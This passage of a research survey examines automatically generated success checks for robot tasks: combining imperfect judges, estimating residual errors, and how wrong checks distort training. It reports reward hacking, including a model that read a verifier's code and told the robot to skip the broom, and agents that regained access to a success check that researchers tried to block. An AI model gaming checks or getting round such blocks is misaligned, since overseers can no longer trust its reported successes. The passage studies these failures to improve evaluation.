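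Whether a flawed recording passes review can depend on what the reviewer checks. In a drum-beating task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced five recordings that passed a review that did not test speed, although four of them exceeded the real robot's joint speed limit. In a separate run with Claude Opus 5.5, a reviewer noticed the speed problem and rejected the first five recordings.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies for five tasks, with 100 recordings per task, and tested each policy 20 times on a real robot in each setting. They compared three sources of recordings:

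| Training recordings | Successes in the original scene | Successes with a new tablecloth and coloured light |
|---|---|---|
| People steering the robot | 84 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Simulated motion, realistic video | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| The same simulated motion, ordinary simulator images | 26 of 100 | 21 of 100 |

The real trials are some evidence that the checks worked. One task was to put a block in a drawer and close it. If the check had accepted many recordings with the drawer open, the policy would probably have learned to leave it open and failed its real trials.

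But the results can't show how much the separate check contributed, because no policy was trained on recordings made without it. The last two rows of the table share a check and a demonstrator, so the gap between them comes from the images. As with AnyTask, good demonstrators could also make up for a weak check. Zhang and colleagues report no error rate for the checks, and five tasks would be too few to estimate one reliably.

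The process is fairly cheap. Rebuilding a scene and producing an accepted demonstrator cost $21 per task on average, including the check. Each further recording cost about $0.80, including its video and review.

### Combining two imperfect judges

Comparing a generated check with a visual judge is most useful where the two disagree, because at least one must be wrong. If the check accepts a rollout that the visual judge rejects, the check may be too lenient. If the check rejects a rollout that the judge accepts, it may have rejected a successful one. Agentic Skill Discovery did not look for these false rejections. AnyTask compares a visual judge with its checks in this way.

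Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 200. The generated check accepts 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures. A visual judge accepts 80% of the successes and 25% of the failures. The check alone accepts 270 attempts, of which 80 (30%) are failures.

If the judges' errors are independent, both would accept 152 successes and 20 failures, so only 12% of the rollouts that pass both would be failures. The judges would disagree on 286 rollouts. A person could watch these in about an hour at 12.8 seconds each, the average time for one of GenSim's human reviewers.

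The benefit shrinks quickly if the visual judge tends to accept the same failures as the check. In the table, only this overlap changes, and the judge's overall accuracy stays the same.

| Overlap of errors | Failures that both accept | All rollouts that both accept | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 20 | 172 | 12% |
| The judge accepts 70% of the check's false acceptances | 56 | 208 | 27% |
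| The judge accepts all of them | 80 | 232 | 34% |

In the last case, requiring both judges to agree gives a worse result than the check alone. It removes no failures and discards 38 real successes. Reviewing the disagreements would not uncover any false acceptances, because the judges agree on all of those rollouts.

Visual judges share errors. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues took each pair of models and divided the number of attempts that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The average over all pairs was 0.28, which they take as a sign that the models see things differently. The ratio for the two best models was 0.27, but each was wrong on about a quarter of the attempts, so independent errors would have given only about 0.14.

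The three best models all misjudged the same 134 attempts, about three times the number expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, and cost roughly three times as much.

A visual judge and a piece of code should share fewer mistakes than two visual judges, because the judge works from images and the code works from exact positions. No study here measures how often their mistakes overlap. Both still depend on the wording of the instruction, so they can make the same mistake when the instruction is vague.

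### Estimating the errors that remain

People can estimate the remaining errors, without knowing how the judges' mistakes overlap, by drawing a random sample of the tasks that passed every automatic test and checking each one by hand. The sample has to include tasks on which all the judges agreed, because errors shared by all the judges would be among them.

Suppose a system has accepted 10,000 tasks, and a person examines 200 of them and finds six with a wrong check. The best estimate of the error rate is 6/200, or 3%, which would mean 300 tasks with wrong checks. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, or about 110 to 640 tasks.

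| Tasks examined | Wrong checks found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 800 | 24 | 3% | 1.9% to 4.4% |

Finding no errors in 200 tasks would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.5%, so some errors could still exist.

These intervals assume that the reviewer is always right, and GenSim's three reviewers passed anywhere from 41% to 80% of tasks. If a reviewer catches a share *s* of the wrong checks and mistakenly faults a share *f* of the right ones, the true error rate is

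(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *q* is the share that the reviewer calls wrong. With *q* = 3%, *s* = 80% and *f* = 1%, the corrected estimate is about 2.5%. If *f* is 3%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would explain all six findings. When errors are rare, it is therefore worth having a second person look at every task that the first one faults.

The reviewer should sample across tasks, because 200 rollouts of the same task would test only one check. For each task, the reviewer needs to look at the starting state as well as several accepted rollouts. Otherwise, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the check and count a drawer that started shut as a success. It also helps to sample easy and hard tasks separately, since the overall error rate can be much lower than the rate on hard tasks. In Agentic Skill Discovery, the error rate was 8% overall but 25% on tasks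 that involve moving an object.

If the developers fix the faults the reviewer finds, the old sample no longer measures the error rate, so they need to draw a new one. Someone also has to examine a random sample of the rejected tasks to estimate how many good ones the system threw away.

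## What a wrong check does to training data, policies and failure counts

The harm from a false acceptance depends on how the system uses the verdict. The drawer check from Section 1 has a mistyped threshold and accepts a drawer up to 10 cm open, so a robot that puts the bowl in the drawer and leaves the drawer 8 cm open passes.

| Use of the check | Effect of the false acceptance |
|---|---|
| Labelling demonstrations | The recording joins the training data as one example among many |
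| Rewarding reinforcement learning | Training makes the robot more likely to leave the drawer open again |
| Admitting a skill to a library | Later tasks can reuse the program that left the drawer open |
| Scoring a policy | The published success rate includes one success too many |

### Random errors and loopholes

Suppose that a check makes errors at random, so that the false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *b* from Section 6 stay the same however the robot failed or succeeded. If one way of doing the task truly succeeds with probability *s*, the check accepts it with probability

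(1 − *b*)*s* + *a*(1 − *s*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*.

As long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, this probability rises with *s*, so the best method still gets the highest average reward. The errors only shrink the differences between methods. With *a* = 2% and *b* = 4%, a true difference of 10 percentage points becomes 9.4, which slows learning slightly.

Random errors also let failed attempts into a set of demonstrations, in a proportion that depends on the success rate (Section 6). But these failures differ from one another. One recording may show a dropped bowl and another a missed handle, so the policy gets few examples of any particular mistake.

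The 10 cm threshold is a loophole because it accepts the same failure every time. In a constructed example, a policy uses the proper method of shutting the drawer in 99% of its attempts and an easier method that leaves it ajar in the other 1%. The proper method works 60% of the time, while the easier one passes the check 95% of the time. In each round, the policy trains only on the attempts that passed, and then uses each method as often as it appeared among them.

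| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the loophole | Success rate according to the check | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 61% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 30% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 0.6% |

Labelling a set of demonstrations once is like the first round of selection, when the loophole barely matters. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, so AnyTask's policies could learn to push objects instead of picking them up. A single round can still do harm if a scripted demonstrator always leaves the drawer ajar, because it can fill the whole dataset with the same mistake.

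In *SEES*, the generated check also ends the practice episode. If such a check accepted a drawer that was 10 cm open, the robot would never practise the last part of the movement.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment, CriticHack, in which a policy was trained on the scores of a learned reward model. The reward model separated successes from failures fairly well overall, but when it compared a success with a failure in which the robot had handled the wrong object, it scored the success higher only about 37% of the time. Training on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the policy was trained on the simulator's own success signal instead, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, not a significant increase.

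### High rewards for rocking in place

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (BIRD, 2026), the comparison of reward-writing methods from Section 1, gives examples of loopholes in rewards that come with a benchmark. A language model writes and revises rewards in rounds, as in Eureka, without seeing the benchmark's own reward (the reference reward). Most of the methods still choose among the candidates by their benchmark scores, so a loophole in the scoring can affect which generated reward is kept.

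Nine of the 67 policies from Section 1 looked unnatural despite earning more than 75% of this reward. All nine came from HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Two of the researchers rated how closely each robot's movement matched what they expected, and they gave these nine at most 2 out of 5.

These ratings alone don't prove that the reward accepted failures, because a walk can look unnatural and still be a walk. Two scripted policies are clearer evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the nine, although rocking in place can't reasonably satisfy an instruction to walk or crawl.

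The raters also judged whether each robot had completed its task. The table shows how closely their ratings followed the benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Correlation of score with completion rating | Correlation of score with naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | Not rated |
| Assistax (a robot helps a patient) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
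| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | Not reported, as nearly all ratings were 0 |

The low correlations don't show that the scores were always wrong, because some outcomes are hard to judge by eye. Forward speed is difficult to estimate when a humanoid flails, and contact force is invisible. In an Assistax task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch earned a high reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. Code that reads the simulator state could easily detect this, but a person watching the video might miss it.

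The two raters agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, and less well on naturalness (0.54). Both belonged to the research team, so a larger study with outside raters would be more convincing.

### A check that an agent wrote for itself

A wrong check can also affect later tasks if an AI agent saves the conclusions it draws from that check. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents practised simulated robot tasks and saved code and written notes in a library for later use. In one setting, the agents practised without instructions or verdicts, so they had to invent their own exercises and write their own checks.

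In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on 16 episodes. Only three were failures, and nothing had moved in any of them, so a test for movement alone could have separated the successes from the failures perfectly. Even three typical failures would have been too few, since a check that accepts half of all failures has a one-in-eight chance of rejecting all three.

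The check reported success on 699 rollouts, and 91% of those verdicts were wrong. The agent also used the check to decide when to stop, so 637 rollouts ended without another attempt to grasp the object. The agent then saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

This run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup but without that check scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The check may not explain the whole gap, because identical setups often gave very different results; two runs of another model differed by 20.9 points. But the 637 abandoned rollouts are direct evidence that the check cut practice short.

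Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent's own check never end practice without independent confirmation, and that notes record their source so that someone can retest them. A library can lower performance even without such a false verdict. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that Claude Opus 5 wrote. In the failures the researchers inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol had reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they failed in a new scene.

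### Agents that read the check

Reinforcement learning finds a loophole by trial and error, but an agent that can read the check may find it immediately. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on RoboDojo, a benchmark with human-written checks. GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot by writing code. Between batches of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 revised a library of skills and notes for GPT-6 Astra to use. In one version, Claude Opus 5.5 learned only whether each attempt had passed. In the other, it also read the check's code and saw partial scores. GPT-6 Astra never had access to the check.

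For 16 of the 25 tasks, the check did not match the instruction. The researchers rewrote these checks to match the instructions, then judged the same attempts with both versions.

| Tasks and check | Success when the learner saw only pass or fail | Success when it read the check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks whose check matched the instruction | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 tasks with a mismatch, original check | 27.8% | 51.6% |
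| The same 16 tasks, rewritten check | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Reading the check nearly doubled the success rate on the mismatched tasks, but the difference was within the noise under the rewritten checks. Reading the check gave no advantage on the nine tasks whose checks already matched. The extra successes therefore came mostly from satisfying the original checks and are little evidence of how well the robot followed instructions.

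One task was to press red buttons the number of times shown on cards, then press a blue button to confirm. The original check required two blue presses at particular points in the sequence. One learner had read this rule, and its library passed the original check in all 20 test attempts but never passed the rewritten check. The other library never passed the original check but passed the rewritten one in 19 attempts.

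Another task was to pick up a broom, pass it to the right hand and sweep blocks into a dustpan. After reading that the check didn't test whether the robot used the broom, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a note telling the robot to carry the blocks in by hand. The rewritten check required the robot to lift the broom and rejected five of the 17 attempts that had passed the original.

Some of what the learner read was useful information that the instruction should have included, such as which way up to put pens in a holder. But the advantage did not carry over to ten new tasks, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts with the library built from pass-or-fail results, 71 with the other library, and 65 with no library.

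The rewritten checks are also only one interpretation of the instructions. Huang and colleagues kept the rule that both arms must return to their starting positions, which 33 of RoboDojo's 42 tasks enforce but only five instructions mention. In a separate set of attempts, they reviewed every disagreement between the original and rewritten checks and found no mistake in the rewritten ones.

Hiding a check from an agent can be difficult. In *SEAR*, policies could call the simulator's success check while they ran, and 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's policies on RoboLab used the result to stop or choose what to do next. When Wang and colleagues tried to block this in a pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both found another way to access the check within one session.

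### Searching for a robot's failures

Developers also use success checks to find where a robot fails, so they can fix its weaknesses or give it more practice. False acceptances hide real failures, while false rejections make the robot appear to fail when it succeeded. If developers rank tasks by how often the robot fails the check, tasks with many false rejections move to the top of the list.

In a constructed example, a robot makes 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks. It actually fails twice at each of 90 easy tasks and 12 times at each of ten hard ones. The checks for four of the easy tasks reject every attempt, and the checks for four of the hard tasks accept every attempt.

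| Tasks | Real failures per task | Recorded failures per task | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy, check rejects everything | 2 | 20 | 1–4 |
| 6 hard, check is right | 12 | 12 | 5–10 |
| 86 easy, check is right | 2 | 2 | 11–96 |
| 4 hard, check accepts everything | 12 | 0 | 97–100 |

The check recorded 324 failures, close to the real total of 300. But the robot is good at the four tasks at the top of the list and bad at the four at the bottom. If the search uses its next 1,000 attempts on variations of the top four, the check will record about 900 successes as failures.

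The RoboDojo results show the same pattern. With the library built from pass-or-fail results, GPT-6 Astra failed the original checks in 231 of 320 attempts on the mismatched tasks, but 64 of those 231 failures (28%) passed the rewritten checks. Six tasks had no recorded successes, so a ranking by failure rate would have put them joint first. The rewritten checks accepted 53 of the 60 attempts on three of these tasks.

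Real failures can also become harder to find as a robot improves. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used simulator-confirmed successes to adjust a scripted controller, raising its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some failures, the object hung in the air at a tray instead of resting in it. A vision-language judge accepted 31.1% of these as successes before the adjustment and 50.0% of those that remained afterwards, although the controller had never trained on the judge's verdicts. The rate rose because a larger share of the remaining objects hung below the tray's rim, where the judge was especially likely to accept them.

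A person who watches the recorded failures will notice the false rejections, but has to watch a sample of accepted attempts to find the hidden failures, as in Section 8. In the constructed example, three random attempts from one of the four tasks with hidden failures would include at least one real failure about 95% of the time.
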